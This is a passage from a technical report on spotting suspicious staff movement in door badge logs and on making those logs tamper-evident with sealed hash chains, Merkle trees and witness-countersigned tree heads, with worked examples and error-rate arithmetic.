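*p*(*i*, *j*) = *n*(*i*, *j*) / *n*(*i*)

where *n*(*i*) is the number of times the person went on from room *i* to another room, and *n*(*i*, *j*) is the number of times that next room was *j*.

In an invented example, a technician has left the staff room 100 times, going 70 times to the pump room, 25 to the storeroom and 5 to the server room. The door to the lower stairs leads to the pump room and the storeroom, so a badge tap there scores 0.70 + 0.25 = 0.95. The door to the upper stairs leads only to the server room, so a tap there scores 0.05. If that is below a threshold calculated from the technician's history, the software flags the tap before the technician reaches the server room. It would probably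 also have flagged some of the five earlier visits, which were all legitimate.

A second version of the model includes routes as well as rooms, so it can flag someone who goes to a familiar room by an unfamiliar staircase. This check is reasonable because most people at the station kept to a few routes. Cheh examined 2,273 combinations of person, starting room and destination, and in 97% of them the person had used no more than five routes.

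Neither version uses the time of day, because shifts at the station changed without a regular pattern and Cheh did not have the rosters. A visit to a familiar room at two in the morning therefore gets the same score as one at two in the afternoon, so a site still needs a separate rule to flag after-hours visits.

### Simulated intruders

The log contained no known attacks, so Cheh added simulated ones. At 5% of the points in the test data, the card holder took a detour by the shortest path to a randomly chosen room, tapping at every reader on the way. Cheh then compared the two models with a much simpler check, which flags a tap only if it leads somewhere the person has never been.

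| Method | Genuine taps wrongly flagged | Simulated taps missed |
|---|---|---|
| List of places the person has visited before | 3% | 35% |
| Sequence of rooms | 9% | 28% |
| Rooms and route | 13% | 20% |
| Pairs of consecutive places | 12% | 16% |

The last row shows a related statistical model that uses only two places at a time. It did better on both measures than the model that uses the full route, so the extra complexity did not obviously help.

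Longer detours were easier to catch. On detours with four taps, the route model missed 32% of the first taps, but only 12% of the second, 9% of the third and 2% of the fourth. An alert would often have come before the intruder reached the room.

Cheh points out that either of the two main models would cut the number of taps staff have to examine by more than 85%, but that is compared with reading the whole log, which hardly anyone does. The railway line has 33 stations and records about 450 taps an hour. At the error rates in the table, the room model would produce about 40 false alerts an hour across the line, and the route model nearly 60.

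The detection rates are probably too high, because the simulated intruders chose their targets at random. The average person's model contained only three of the station's 62 rooms, so a random target was usually somewhere that person had never been, and a simple list of visited places flagged 65% of the simulated taps. A real insider is more likely to want something in a room they already use. When Cheh restricted the detours to familiar rooms, the list flagged none of them. The Markov models still detected some, because the intruder moved between those rooms in an unusual order. The models did better when the intruder visited more rooms.

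The simulation also inflated the false-alarm rates. After each detour, the card holder's next genuine tap appeared to start from the wrong room, and the software tended to flag it. If each detour caused one genuine tap to be flagged, this could account for about five percentage points of the false-alarm rate. Even without those false alarms, the route model would wrongly flag about 8% of taps.

The only real events that Cheh could treat as abnormal were 449 badge taps that the door system had already refused. The route model flagged 340 of them.

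### Sequences that should be impossible

Some movements are suspicious regardless of a person's habits. If the only way to an office is through a lobby with a badge reader, and a badge opens the office without first opening the lobby, then the holder tailgated, someone else has the badge, or a record is missing.

Mavroeidis, Vishi and Jøsang (2018), in *A Framework for Data-Driven Physical Security and Insider Threat Detection*, built a system to look for such gaps. The system applies rules to an ontology, a structured description of people, badges, rooms and devices and how they relate to one another. One rule flags anyone who opens a secure room or logs in to a computer without having entered the building. Another flags double entries, as anti-passback does.

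The detection method was tested with staged break-ins at the University of Oslo in July 2017. In the one described in full, an intruder called V came in at 22:41 with a colleague, K, who used his own card for both of them. V took the stairs from the eighth floor to the ninth and at 22:45 opened the office of a third person, P, with a passcode he had apparently watched P type. V took a flash drive from the office. K had left by then, so V had to use his own card to get out.

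The software found three contradictions:

- Someone had opened P's office, but P had not entered the building.
- A device had joined the wireless network with V's credentials, but V had not entered either.
- V had left a building that he had never entered.

Only the second and third point to V, and neither would have appeared if he had used his own card on the way in. The first would not have appeared either if he had opened the office while P was elsewhere in the building.

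Ten master's students each investigated one staged scenario after an hour's training, an eleventh worked through all ten, and all of them identified the insiders. This is encouraging, but the experiment mostly tests how well the system supports an investigation. In the case above, the student knew from the start which office the intruder had entered, and when P had left it and come back. Mavroeidis and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, so the experiment does not show how often the rules would raise an alarm on an ordinary day.

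Cheh checked 17 months of badge records from a railway station and found 3,999 cases in which someone tapped at an inner door without having tapped at a door they must have passed through. That is almost eight a day, and 201 of the 781 card holders did it at least once. Cheh counts all the cases as tailgating, after confirming that each skipped reader had recorded at least one tap during the 17 months. A reader that was broken for a week would still pass this test, so some of the cases may have other causes.

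These cases would make poor alarms, because nearly all of them probably come from colleagues holding doors for each other. They are more useful for showing where people tailgate. Most of the missing taps were at staircases and station entrances, but a sizeable number were at corridors leading to critical equipment rooms, where a turnstile or camera might be worth the money.

Held-open alarms were a poor indicator of tailgating. Cheh watched five doors for a total of eight hours and matched the observations to the log. Only three of the 12 held-open events involved tailgating.

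Analysis of badge data cannot flag people who are missing from the records. Cheh compared the paper sign-in book for a server room with the card log and found that, in 36 of 80 visits, visitors who had signed the book were missing from the log.

### Tests in offices

An office building has more possible routes than a station, so individual paths are harder to model. In *Physical Access Log Analysis*, Poh, Lee and colleagues compared people with their peers instead. They used 2018 data from a company with more than 5,000 employees, over 300 doors and about 27,000 entries on a normal weekday. Their software sorted employees into eight groups by job, department, doors used and times of entry. Each person's daily risk score was the distance between their behaviour and the centre of their group.

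Poh and colleagues describe three high-scoring cases. One was a temporary pass that several visitors had shared and that opened a highly restricted area. This was a real weakness, and the company tightened its rules on temporary passes. Another was an employee who came in on days off. The third was a person who kept different hours from co-workers, possibly because of work elsewhere, and the researchers left that case open. None of the three cases turned out to involve theft, and without error rates there is no way to know how many similar cases the software missed.

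In *Security Log Analysis with Explainable Machine Learning* (2021), Aronsson and Bengtsson used records of 671 people and 14 doors to train neural networks to compress and reconstruct door events. A network gets good at reconstructing common events, so a large error suggests that an event is unusual. They report that this reduced the number of events to inspect by hand by 95.6%. That figure measures only how few events the software flagged, so picking 4.4% of events at random would achieve the same reduction but be useless for detecting suspicious movement.

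No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test methods for detecting suspicious movement on real staff door records, with or without language models. The nearest work uses other data. *Behavior-Based Anomaly Detection in Access and Usage Control for Smart Home Environments* (Alajramy, 2025) scores requests in smart homes, and *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tests language models on synthetic office and login records. Manufacturers are already promoting the idea. In SecurityWorldMarket's *How AI can transform Access Control Systems* (2025), a director at Acre Security, which bought the developer of a language model for door systems, describes AI as "a kind of watchdog". A language model might well be good at checking a flagged entry against work orders and shift messages, which people do slowly, but how many false alerts this would remove is unknown.

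### Why most alerts are false

Thefts are so rare that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a site has 400 staff who generate 4,000 door events a day, and the software wrongly flags 0.5% of those events, a far lower error rate than any in Cheh's tests. The site would get 20 false alerts a day, or 7,300 a year. If there is one theft a year and the software catches it, about one alert in 7,300 is real.

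More generally, if a site has *N* innocent events and *m* real incidents a year, and the software flags a share *f* of the innocent events and catches a share *d* of the incidents, then

share of alerts that are real = *md* / (*md* + *Nf*)

When *m* is 1 and *N* is 1.46 million, the result depends almost entirely on *f*, and improving *d* hardly matters. If *f* were 9%, as in the room model, the same site would get 360 false alerts a day. Checking them at five minutes each would take 30 hours of work a day.

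Scoring each person once a day, as Poh and colleagues do, leaves fewer chances for error. At the same 0.5% error rate, 400 daily scores produce two false alerts a day, or 730 a year.

This works only if the software weighs the day's events together and tolerates one odd entry in an otherwise normal day. If it scored each event separately and then combined the alerts for each person, someone with ten events a day would have a 1 − 0.995¹⁰ chance, or about 4.9%, of at least one false flag, assuming the errors were independent. Across 400 people, that would still mean nearly 20 people falsely flagged each day, rather than two.

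### Night staff and repair staff

Cheh measured how repetitive each person's movements were and found that people with irregular patterns had more false alarms on average. They made up 71% of card holders but only 37% of taps. Many were maintenance staff, who go wherever repairs are needed. Station operators, who spend most of their shifts in the same few rooms, were much easier to model.

A model trained on everybody learns mainly from the day shift, which produces most of the data, so it may fit night staff poorly even if their movements are very regular. Partly for this reason, Aronsson and Bengtsson divided people into four groups, two of which worked more nights and weekends, and trained separate models for each.

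An average false-alarm rate can hide large differences between groups of staff. Suppose 360 of the 400 staff work regular days and have a false-alarm rate of 0.2% per day, while the other 40 do night or repair work and have a rate of 3.2%. The average is still 0.5%, which gives 730 false alerts a year. But each of the 40 triggers almost 12 of them on average, compared with fewer than one for each member of the day staff.

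That is unfair to the 40, who have to keep explaining that they were doing their jobs. It also weakens security, because reviewers who have cleared the same repair technician eleven times will probably not look hard at the twelfth alert, even though a technician with a reason to be anywhere is well placed to steal.

Better information about people's work helps distinguish suspicious movement from normal visits. Cheh matched door records with equipment logs for four rooms, and treated a visit as normal if a device in the room had just failed. This cut the false-alarm rate for some irregular users by an average of 45 percentage points. The test was small, but an AI data centre has detailed records of failed hardware and could use the same method. Comparing people with others in the same job also helps, as long as the group is large enough and the job records are correct. Poh and colleagues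 warn that many people in their data had no clear job title or department.

New employees are hard to score because they have no history. Cheh found that it took about 37 days of activity before the false-alarm rate for any one person stayed reliably below 40%.

### Insiders who keep to their habits

If an engineer who works in a data hall every day copies model weights there during a normal workday, the badge record will show the usual door at the usual time, and every method described here will score it as normal. These methods would also score the false entries at Google as normal, because they were at Linwei Ding's own building on working days.

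Poh and colleagues acknowledge that their software would also miss insiders who work together while each behaves normally. For example, one insider could open the door and another could take the drive.

A patient insider can also change what counts as normal. Aronsson and Bengtsson suggest training only on recent data, because people's routines change. But if someone visits a new room once a month, then once a fortnight, then every week, a model trained this way will gradually come to classify the visits as normal. Keeping an older version of the model for comparison would make this harder, but would also cause more false alarms about people who have changed jobs.

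Learned detection should work better against an outsider with a stolen badge, who doesn't know the owner's routine, than against an AI company's own staff. *Behavior-Based Anomaly Detection in Log Data of Physical Access Control Systems* (2022) reports a proof of concept that detected stolen and cloned cards in a building's door log.

### Ranking people for review

Defenders of these systems can reply that reviewers could use the scores to choose which records to check first, rather than treating each high score as an alarm. Poh and colleagues let the security manager choose how many people to examine each day, so the workload is fixed whatever the error rate. Cheh similarly expected staff to check flagged taps against video.

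ASIS International, a professional body for security practitioners, calls a single late-night badge event "noise" but regards a run of after-hours visits as more informative if it starts soon after the badge holder is refused a promotion. SecurityInfoWatch's *Access Data = Risk Insight* likewise describes access data as context for an investigation, not as evidence of bad intent.

Reviewing only the highest scores each day keeps the workload manageable but is less effective for finding rare events. A reviewer who checks the top five every day does 1,825 reviews a year to find one incident, and misses it if it ranks sixth. A daily list may also arrive after the thief has left. Adding personnel information may help, but many people who are refused promotion work late for innocent reasons. ASIS International bases its claim on patterns that organisations found in the records of known insiders.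 Judging how useful those patterns are also requires knowing how often they appear in everyone else's records. Combining badge records with personnel files also raises privacy questions and, in some places, legal ones.

Ranking is most convincing after something has already gone wrong. Suppose a drive is missing, 25 people entered the hall that week, and one of them took it. Before looking at any scores, the chance that a particular person did it is 4%. If the software flags 80% of guilty people and 10% of innocent ones, a flag raises that to

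(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.96) = 25%

A one-in-four chance is a good reason to watch someone's video first, but not nearly enough to accuse them. The calculation also assumes that the thief is among the 25 and did not tailgate into the hall.

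## Sealed logs and Certificate Transparency: making tampering detectable

Every search, alarm and risk score described so far depends on the log still containing what the door system first recorded. In an ordinary log, an administrator who can edit the database could replace one badge number with another or delete an entry without leaving a trace. Cryptography can ensure that anyone who later checks the log properly will detect the change, though it cannot stop the administrator from making it.

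### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes whether the input is a single door event or a year of video. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. An auditor who keeps the hash of a log can hash the log again later and see whether it has changed.

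This works only if whoever edits the log can't also change the hash. If the door system stores each event's hash beside the event, an administrator who edits the event can calculate a new hash. Linking the hashes in a chain doesn't prevent this by itself. Each hash in a chain covers both the new event and the previous hash, so editing one event changes every hash after it, but the administrator can recalculate those too. For the 400-person site in the previous section, recalculating a year's hashes, covering 1.46 million door events, would take an ordinary computer a few seconds.

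A digital signature makes forgery much harder. As with a PIV card, only someone with the private key can create a signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. A message authentication code (MAC) is faster to compute, but it uses the same secret key to create and check the code, so anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one.

A door controller that signs its own events has to store the secret key. If it uses a single key, an intruder who takes over the controller gets that key and can sign a rewritten version of everything the controller ever recorded.

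### A key that changes with every entry

In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed replacing the key after each entry and erasing the old one. They designed the log for a machine that an attacker might eventually capture. Among other uses, they suggested logging people entering and leaving a secured area.

In a door system, the machine at risk would be the controller, and a trusted server in a safer place would check its log. The two start with the same secret key, *A₀*. For entry number *j*, the controller takes these steps:

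1. It derives an encryption key from the current secret key and the type of entry, such as "refusal": *Kⱼ* = H("Encryption Key", *Wⱼ*, *Aⱼ*).
2. It encrypts the event with *Kⱼ*, which gives *Cⱼ*.
3. It extends the hash chain: *Yⱼ* = H(*Yⱼ₋₁*, *Cⱼ*, *Wⱼ*).
4. It seals the new chain value: *Zⱼ* = MAC(*Aⱼ*, *Yⱼ*).
5. It stores *Wⱼ*, *Cⱼ*, *Yⱼ* and *Zⱼ* as the log entry.
6. It calculates the next secret key, *Aⱼ₊₁* = H("Increment Hash", *Aⱼ*), and erases *Aⱼ* and *Kⱼ*.

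H is a hash function, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. The server can derive every key from *A₀*. An intruder who finds *A₄* on the controller can derive *A₅* and all later keys, but not *A₃*.

### One altered record

Suppose a log contains a start-up record, entry 0, followed by three door events. To keep the example readable, the entries are unencrypted, so *Cⱼ* is just the event.

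| Entry | Event | Chain value | Seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:10:31, badge 0071 5533, entry granted | *Y₁* = H(*Y₀*, *C₁*, *W₁*) | *Z₁* = MAC(*A₁*, *Y₁*) |
| 2 | 02:14:07, badge 0071 5520, entry granted | *Y₂* = H(*Y₁*, *C₂*, *W₂*) | *Z₂* = MAC(*A₂*, *Y₂*) |
| 3 | 02:31:50, exit request | *Y₃* = H(*Y₂*, *C₃*, *W₃*) | *Z₃* = MAC(*A₃*, *Y₃*) |

An intruder takes over the controller at three in the morning and finds *A₄* in its memory. The intruder changes the badge number in entry 2 from 0071 5520 to 0071 5533 to hide the use of T. Brandt's badge.

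The altered entry no longer matches *Y₂*, so the intruder recalculates *Y₂* and then *Y₃*, which depends on it. Both calculations are easy because they involve no secret. But the seals *Z₂* and *Z₃* match only the old chain values, and making new ones requires *A₂* and *A₃*, which the controller has erased. When the server next checks the log, it derives *A₂* from *A₀*, calculates the seal that entry 2 should have, and finds a different one stored there. Entry 1 still passes, so an investigator can tell that the first change is in entry 2. Recovering the original badge number would require another copy of the log.

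The server has to check every seal, because the intruder can use *A₄* to add a fourth entry that continues the altered chain and has a valid seal. If the server checked only the latest seal, it would miss the alteration. Encryption is a second safeguard, because without *K₂* the intruder cannot produce a replacement for entry 2 that the server will decrypt into a sensible event.

Other changes to the same log would have these results:

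| What the intruder does | What the server finds |
|---|---|
| Deletes entry 2 | The second event has a seal made with *A₃* instead of *A₂* |
| Swaps entries 2 and 3 | Neither seal matches |
| Deletes entries 2 and 3 | The remaining entry passes, but the log ends too early |
| Adds a false entry 4 | Every entry passes |

A log with entries cut off the end looks like a genuine earlier version. The intruder cannot add to it, because the next entry would need *A₂*. The server can detect the cut only if more entries were due. Schneier and Kelsey's design ends a finished log with a closing entry, after which the controller erases its last key and nobody can shorten or extend the log undetected. A log that is still running needs some other way to reveal missing entries, such as an entry due every minute.

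Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that nothing protects entries written after the intruder takes over. They also assume that the machine can erase a key completely. Flash memory may keep old copies of data for some time, so the manufacturer would have to design the controller to store the key somewhere it can reliably overwrite.

### When the seal is useful, and who can break it

A controller with a permanent, reliable connection can send each event to the server at once, so an intruder who later takes over the controller gains nothing by rewriting its copy. Sealing at the controller matters most during an outage, when the only copy of the events may be on the controller next to the door. Some controllers could hold months of events.

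Because the entries are encrypted, the server can limit an auditor's review to refusals and alarms by providing only the keys for those entries. The auditor can't see everyone else's movements or use the keys to forge anything. If the auditor asks for an ordinary entry and describes it as a refusal, the key they get won't work, because each key is calculated partly from the entry's type.

Setting up the log requires an exchange of messages, because an intruder could otherwise delete the whole log and claim it never started. For a door network with no outside connection, a courier can carry the messages. Schneier and Kelsey also describe a version of about 22 digits, short enough to read over the telephone.

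The server is the weak point, because anyone who controls it can derive every key from *A₀* and rewrite the whole log. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter criticise such designs for relying on a trusted server and for giving the public no way to check the log. In a door system, the administrator most able to alter records may also run that server.

Schneier and Kelsey offer partial remedies. *A₀* can be split among several machines, so that a set number of them must cooperate to recover it. The machines can also exchange their latest chain values and record them in each other's logs. If every controller did this with its neighbours, someone rewriting last week's events at one door would also have to rewrite the logs of the doors that had recorded its chain values. Using digital signatures instead of the MAC would let outsiders check entries without being able to forge them. According to a mailing-list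 message by Travis H. (2006), *Interesting bit of a quote*, Kelsey later credited the cryptographer Jason Holt with this change and said it made such logs far more practical.

### Eight door events in a tree

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the log's operator might be dishonest, so outsiders need a way to check the log without sharing a secret with the operator.

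A hash chain would work in principle. If an auditor holds the operator's signed copy of the latest chain value, the operator cannot change an earlier event without breaking the chain. But proving that one event belongs to the chain means sending data for every event after it. Crosby and Wallach calculated that the proof for a random event in a log of 80 million would average 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes.

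Their solution was to arrange the hashes in a tree. The formulas below follow Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the specification for a public system that uses almost the same tree. The operator first hashes each event separately, so event 5 gives *h₅* = H(0, event 5). It then hashes the results in pairs, so *h₄₅* = H(1, *h₄*, *h₅*), and continues until one hash is left. The 0 and 1 at the start prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an event. With eight events, numbered 0 to 7, the tree looks like this:

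```
                      R8
             /                 \
         h0123                 h4567
        /     \               /     \
     h01       h23         h45       h67
    /   \     /   \       /   \     /   \
   h0   h1   h2   h3     h4   h5   h6   h7
```

The hash at the top, *R₈*, depends on all eight events. The operator signs this hash together with the number of events and the time, and the result is called a tree head.

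Suppose event 5 is Brandt's entry, and an investigator who holds the tree head wants proof that the entry was in the log when the operator signed it. The operator sends the event and three hashes: *h₄*, *h₆₇* and *h₀₁₂₃*. The investigator calculates:

- *h₅* = H(0, event 5)
- *h₄₅* = H(1, *h₄*, *h₅*)
- *h₄₅₆₇* = H(1, *h₄₅*, *h₆₇*)
- *R₈* = H(1, *h₀₁₂₃*, *h₄₅₆₇*)

If the last line matches the signed value, event 5 was in the log exactly as the investigator received it. The investigator still cannot read the other seven events. An operator who had changed the badge number would need to find other hashes that produce the same *R₈*, which is infeasible.

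The operator can also prove that it has only added to the log. Suppose an auditor kept the tree head from when the log had six events. The hash at the top was then

*R₆* = H(1, *h₀₁₂₃*, *h₄₅*)

and with eight events it is

*R₈* = H(1, *h₀₁₂₃*, H(1, *h₄₅*, *h₆₇*))

The operator sends *h₀₁₂₃*, *h₄₅* and *h₆₇*. The auditor uses the first two to recalculate *R₆* and all three to recalculate *R₈*. If both match their signed values, the first six events are the same in both versions. If the operator had altered event 2 in the meantime, no set of three hashes would produce both results.

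For a log of *n* events, an inclusion proof, which shows that an event is in the log, contains at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. A consistency proof, which shows that one version of the log extends another, contains at most one more. Doubling the size of the log therefore adds only one hash to each maximum. For the 1.46 million events that the 400-person site records in a year, an inclusion proof contains at most 21 hashes (672 bytes) and a consistency proof at most 22 (704 bytes).

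### Speed, storage and complete search results

Crosby and Wallach tested a prototype on four million events from 13 of their department's servers. They replayed the events 20 times to make a log of 80 million. The software ran on one core of a 2.4-gigahertz processor.

| Task | Speed | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an event and signing a new tree head | 1,750 a second | – |
| Adding an event, with signatures computed elsewhere | 10,500 a second | – |
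| Proving that one of the latest five million events is included | 8,600 a second | 2,400 bytes |
| Proving that any event in the log is included | 32 a second | 3,100 bytes |
| Proving that the log extends an earlier version | 10,500 to 18,000 a second | 1,200 to 2,500 bytes, depending on the gap |

The speed fell to 32 proofs a second because the full log didn't fit in memory and the computer had to fetch data from disk. The proofs were larger than the hashes alone would require, partly because each hash came with 20 bytes of searchable labels. The tree took up 13.6 gigabytes, or about 170 bytes per event, almost as much as the events themselves.

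A door system produces far less data. Even this old computer could have added and signed a year of events from the 400-person site in about 14 minutes, and the tree would have taken up about 250 megabytes.

A Merkle tree lets the operator prove one entry while keeping the others private, which for door records is a stronger reason to use it than speed. The log is small enough that the operator could send an outside auditor a full copy every night, and the auditor could detect any later change by comparing copies. But the auditor would then have a record of where every employee went. The operator could instead send only a hash of the day's log, but proving a single entry would then mean revealing the rest of that day's events.

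Searchable labels let an investigator who asks for all after-hours entries check that the list is complete. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the operator labels each after-hours event, and a hash higher in the tree carries the label if anything below it does. If only events 2 and 5 in a log of eight are labelled, the operator sends those two events and the unlabelled hashes *h₀₁*, *h₃*, *h₄* and *h₆₇*. Together they account for all eight events, so the investigator can verify that no labelled event is missing. An auditor still has to check that the operator labelled events correctly. With similar labels, an operator can delete expired records and prove that it removed no others.

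### Certificate Transparency and signed receipts

The best-known hash trees are in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. A browser uses a certificate to confirm that it has reached the real site. If an issuer gives a criminal a certificate for a bank's address, the bank can find it in the logs and have it revoked. Transparency.dev's *And that's a wrap!* (2025), a summary of a conference held that October, calls Certificate Transparency the longest-established and most stable system of its kind.

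RFC 6962 was the original specification for Certificate Transparency. Laurie and colleagues' experimental specification, RFC 9162, formally replaced it in 2021, but operators have been moving to a newer design that serves the log's hash tree as static files. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* lists two production logs of this newer type and describes its RFC 6962 logs as retired. The newer logs still rely on hash trees, so the change matters mainly to people who run logs.

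Laurie and colleagues point out that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. Its signed receipts would suit door logs. When a certificate log accepts an entry, it immediately returns a receipt, which is a signed promise to add the entry to the tree within a fixed time. If the operator later cannot prove that it did so, anyone with the receipt can show that it broke the promise.

A door server could send a similar receipt to the controller for every event. If an administrator then dropped Brandt's entry before it reached the tree, the controller would still have the receipt. Somebody would have to compare the receipts with the tree, preferably on a machine the administrator doesn't control.

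Browsers can also enforce certificate logging by rejecting any certificate that comes without evidence of logging, and doors lack an equivalent. A controller could keep the door locked until a log receipt arrived, but then a network failure would lock everyone out. A site might accept that risk for a vault of backup drives but probably not for a data hall where equipment needs urgent repairs.

### Different histories for different readers

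A dishonest operator can keep two trees, showing the company's security team one that contains Brandt's entry and an outside auditor one that omits it. Each tree has valid signatures and passes every inclusion and consistency check. The team and the auditor can detect the deception only by comparing tree heads.

Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but leave the solution outside their specification. Crosby and Wallach suggest that everyone who receives a tree head pass it on to the auditors, or that the operator publish it where everyone will see the same version. At least one auditor has to be honest and check.

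The method now coming into use relies on witnesses, independent organisations that countersign tree heads. When a log's operator submits a new tree head, it must include a proof that the new version of the log extends the last one the witness signed. The witness checks the proof and adds its signature. Valsorda explains in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* that this takes few resources because the witness needs to store only the latest tree head for each log. Witnesses don't check whether the entries are true. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* says they "are not concerned with the contents" of a log.

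Readers can require a minimum number of witness signatures. If there are *n* witnesses and each reader requires *q* signatures, then two conflicting tree heads must have at least

2*q* − *n*

witnesses in common. An honest witness will not sign both, so this is the smallest number of witnesses that the operator has to corrupt. If readers require two of three, the number is one. If they require all three, it is three, but then a single witness that goes offline prevents the operator from publishing a tree head that readers will accept.

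If readers accept signatures from any three of ten witnesses, the formula gives a negative number, so the operator doesn't need to corrupt anyone. It can show one history to three witnesses and another to three others. Valsorda's remedy is to give the log's monitors signatures from at least eight of the ten, so that any three witnesses a reader relies on must include at least one of the eight.

The calculation assumes that the witnesses are independent of the operator. Valsorda's organisation, Geomys, built a demonstration log of encryption keys that requires signatures from two of three witnesses, run by Google, the privacy company Mullvad and Geomys itself. Geomys could therefore sign two different histories and show one to Google and the other to Mullvad, so that each history had the two signatures it needed. This hardly matters for a demonstration, but a company that wants others to trust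 its door log should not count its own witness towards the required number of signatures.

An operator can also hide a recent entry by giving an auditor yesterday's genuine tree head and claiming it is the latest. Valsorda's first version had this flaw, and he fixed it by checking the times on the witnesses' signatures.

### Witness services in 2025 and 2026

Witnessing is still a new service. Valsorda arranged signatures for his log through the Witness Network, a public list of logs and witnesses, and reports that they added less than a second to each update. Transparency.dev, which is connected with the Google team that develops much of the software, says custodians around the world run 15 small dedicated devices called ArmoredWitnesses. However, the Google team backs all 15, and Transparency.dev wants more independent organisations to take part.

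Several operators offer witnesses for testing. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes one that is monitored but doesn't page anyone if it fails. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* describes a test witness and a "staging" witness, which is for trials under realistic conditions. The company has tested the staging witness with 50,000 logs. In the second half of 2026, its production witness was still under construction and had no launch date. Google offers development and staging witnesses while it prepares one for production, and invites organisations that need a guaranteed level of service to contact it.

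A company that wanted dependable witnesses for its door log in 2026 might therefore have done better to arrange its own. Two companies that share a building are natural candidates. A landlord that logs the gate and a tenant that logs its own cage, for example, could countersign each other's tree heads. They have different interests, and neither would see the other's door records.

*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) sets out rules for a private log of this kind. It is an early draft that one person submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an agreed standard. The entries stay with the operator, and only signed tree heads leave the site. The operator has to announce the longest interval between tree heads, so that a missing one is a warning sign. It also has to name its witnesses, and a witness it runs itself doesn't count.

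Under Mih's rules, an operator cannot claim outside assurance for entries made since the last witnessed tree head. If the site publishes tree heads on the hour, an administrator has almost 46 minutes to rewrite Brandt's 02:14:07 entry before a witness signs one that covers it. Publishing every minute cuts that to 53 seconds.

Frequent tree heads reveal how busy the building is, because each one includes the number of entries. An outsider who saw the count jump at three in the morning could infer that something had happened. Mih suggests adding dummy entries where this is a concern, but doesn't say how many.

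### Sealing at the controller or the server

A site that wants a tamper-evident door log has to decide where to start protecting events.

| | Sealing at the controller | Sealing at the server |
|---|---|---|
| Protection begins | When the controller writes the event | When the event reaches the server |
| Events stored during an outage | Protected | Exposed until the connection returns |
| Equipment to change | Every controller | One central system |
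| Main weakness | The controller is close to the door, where an intruder may reach it | An administrator may alter events before they enter the tree |

Sealed logs and Certificate Transparency can work together. The controller seals each event by Schneier and Kelsey's method, which needs only a few quick calculations. The server then puts the sealed entries into a tree and sends the tree heads to witnesses. To change an event before it enters the tree, a server administrator would have to forge the controller's seal. Someone other than the administrator should hold *A₀* to prevent such forgery.

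Older controllers may not have enough memory to store a chain value and a seal with each event. An event on Schneider Electric's Continuum line takes 68 bytes. A 32-byte chain value and a 32-byte seal would nearly double that, so a controller that could store 12 hours of events would store only about six.

The seal should cover the credential number that the controller received, since the server adds the name later from a list of badge holders. An administrator who cannot alter a sealed entry can still edit that list to assign the number to someone else. Changes to the list, reader labels and access rights therefore need to go into the same protected log, so that an investigator can work out who the badge was assigned to when it was used.

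A tree also preserves the times recorded by the controllers' clocks, even if they are wrong. But a witnessed tree head from 02:15 proves that every entry it covers existed by then. To establish the earliest possible time as well, the server could send each new tree head to the controllers, which would record it in their own chains. Any entry that follows the 02:14 tree head in a controller's chain must have been made after 02:14.

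### Gaps in the log

Sealing the controller's sequence numbers makes them more useful. If entries 48213 and 48215 arrive without 48214, an entry is missing, and nobody can renumber the entries to hide the gap. But if no new entries arrive, the sequence numbers don't show whether the door went unused or the controller failed.

Heartbeats, which are entries that a controller writes at regular intervals to record that it is working, can reveal gaps in a log. If a controller writes one every minute and its log has none from 02:10 to 02:25, either the controller was off or somebody has removed part of the log. A network failure looks different, because the heartbeats from that period arrive late but complete.

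Fifty controllers each writing one heartbeat a minute would add about 26 million entries a year to the 400-person site's 1.46 million door events. The log would be 19 times as large, but an inclusion proof would grow only from 21 hashes to 25.

Heartbeats are a good way to detect someone cutting the power or deleting a stretch of the log. They are weak against an intruder who has taken over the controller, who can keep them going while leaving out everything else.

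### Salts

A hash hides an event only if nobody can guess it, and door records are easy to guess. With 400 badges, 100 readers and 86,400 seconds in a day, there are about 3.5 billion possible entries a day. A modern graphics card can compute billions of SHA-256 hashes a second, so someone with the hash of one entry could try every possibility within seconds and learn who went where.

Outsiders do receive such hashes. In the proof for event 5, one of the three hashes was *h₄*, which comes from a single event that may concern another employee. Consistency proofs can also contain hashes of single events. In an example from Laurie and colleagues, a log grows from three entries to seven, and the proof includes the hashes of two individual entries.

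The solution is to add a salt, a random value that is different for every entry. The leaf hash becomes H(0, salt, event). With a 16-byte salt, an attacker would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ salts for each guessed event, which is far too many. The operator stores the salt with the event and gives both to an investigator entitled to check that entry. If the operator later erases the event and the salt, the hash left in the tree no longer reveals anything useful.

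Valsorda solved a similar problem with email addresses differently, using a hash that only the holder of a private key can calculate but anyone can verify. The same address always produces the same hash, so users can search the log for their own entries. In a door log, this would let an outsider follow one person's movements without knowing their name. Random salts prevent this by making every entry look unrelated.

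### Failed checks, false events and missing ones

A proof can fail even when nobody has tampered with the log. IPng Networks had to retire one of its 2026 certificate logs because of a software bug. If staff restore a door server from last night's backup, it will also fail its next check, because it has lost entries that a witness has already countersigned. Under Mih's rules, the witness must then refuse to sign and treat the failure as evidence that the log has changed, instead of trying again. A site therefore needs a procedure for ending a damaged log and starting a new one, with a signed explanation. Otherwise, someone could remove a day's entries and claim to have restored a backup.

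These designs detect deletion but don't prevent it. An intruder who destroys every copy of the log leaves evidence that records existed, but not of what they contained. Protecting the contents requires separate copies, write-once storage, or administrators who cannot access every copy.

The controller seals false events in the same way as true ones, so sealing would not have exposed the borrowed badge at Google or the wrong door label in the Letby case. Staff can correct such an error only by adding a new entry, but that entry also shows when they noticed the mistake.

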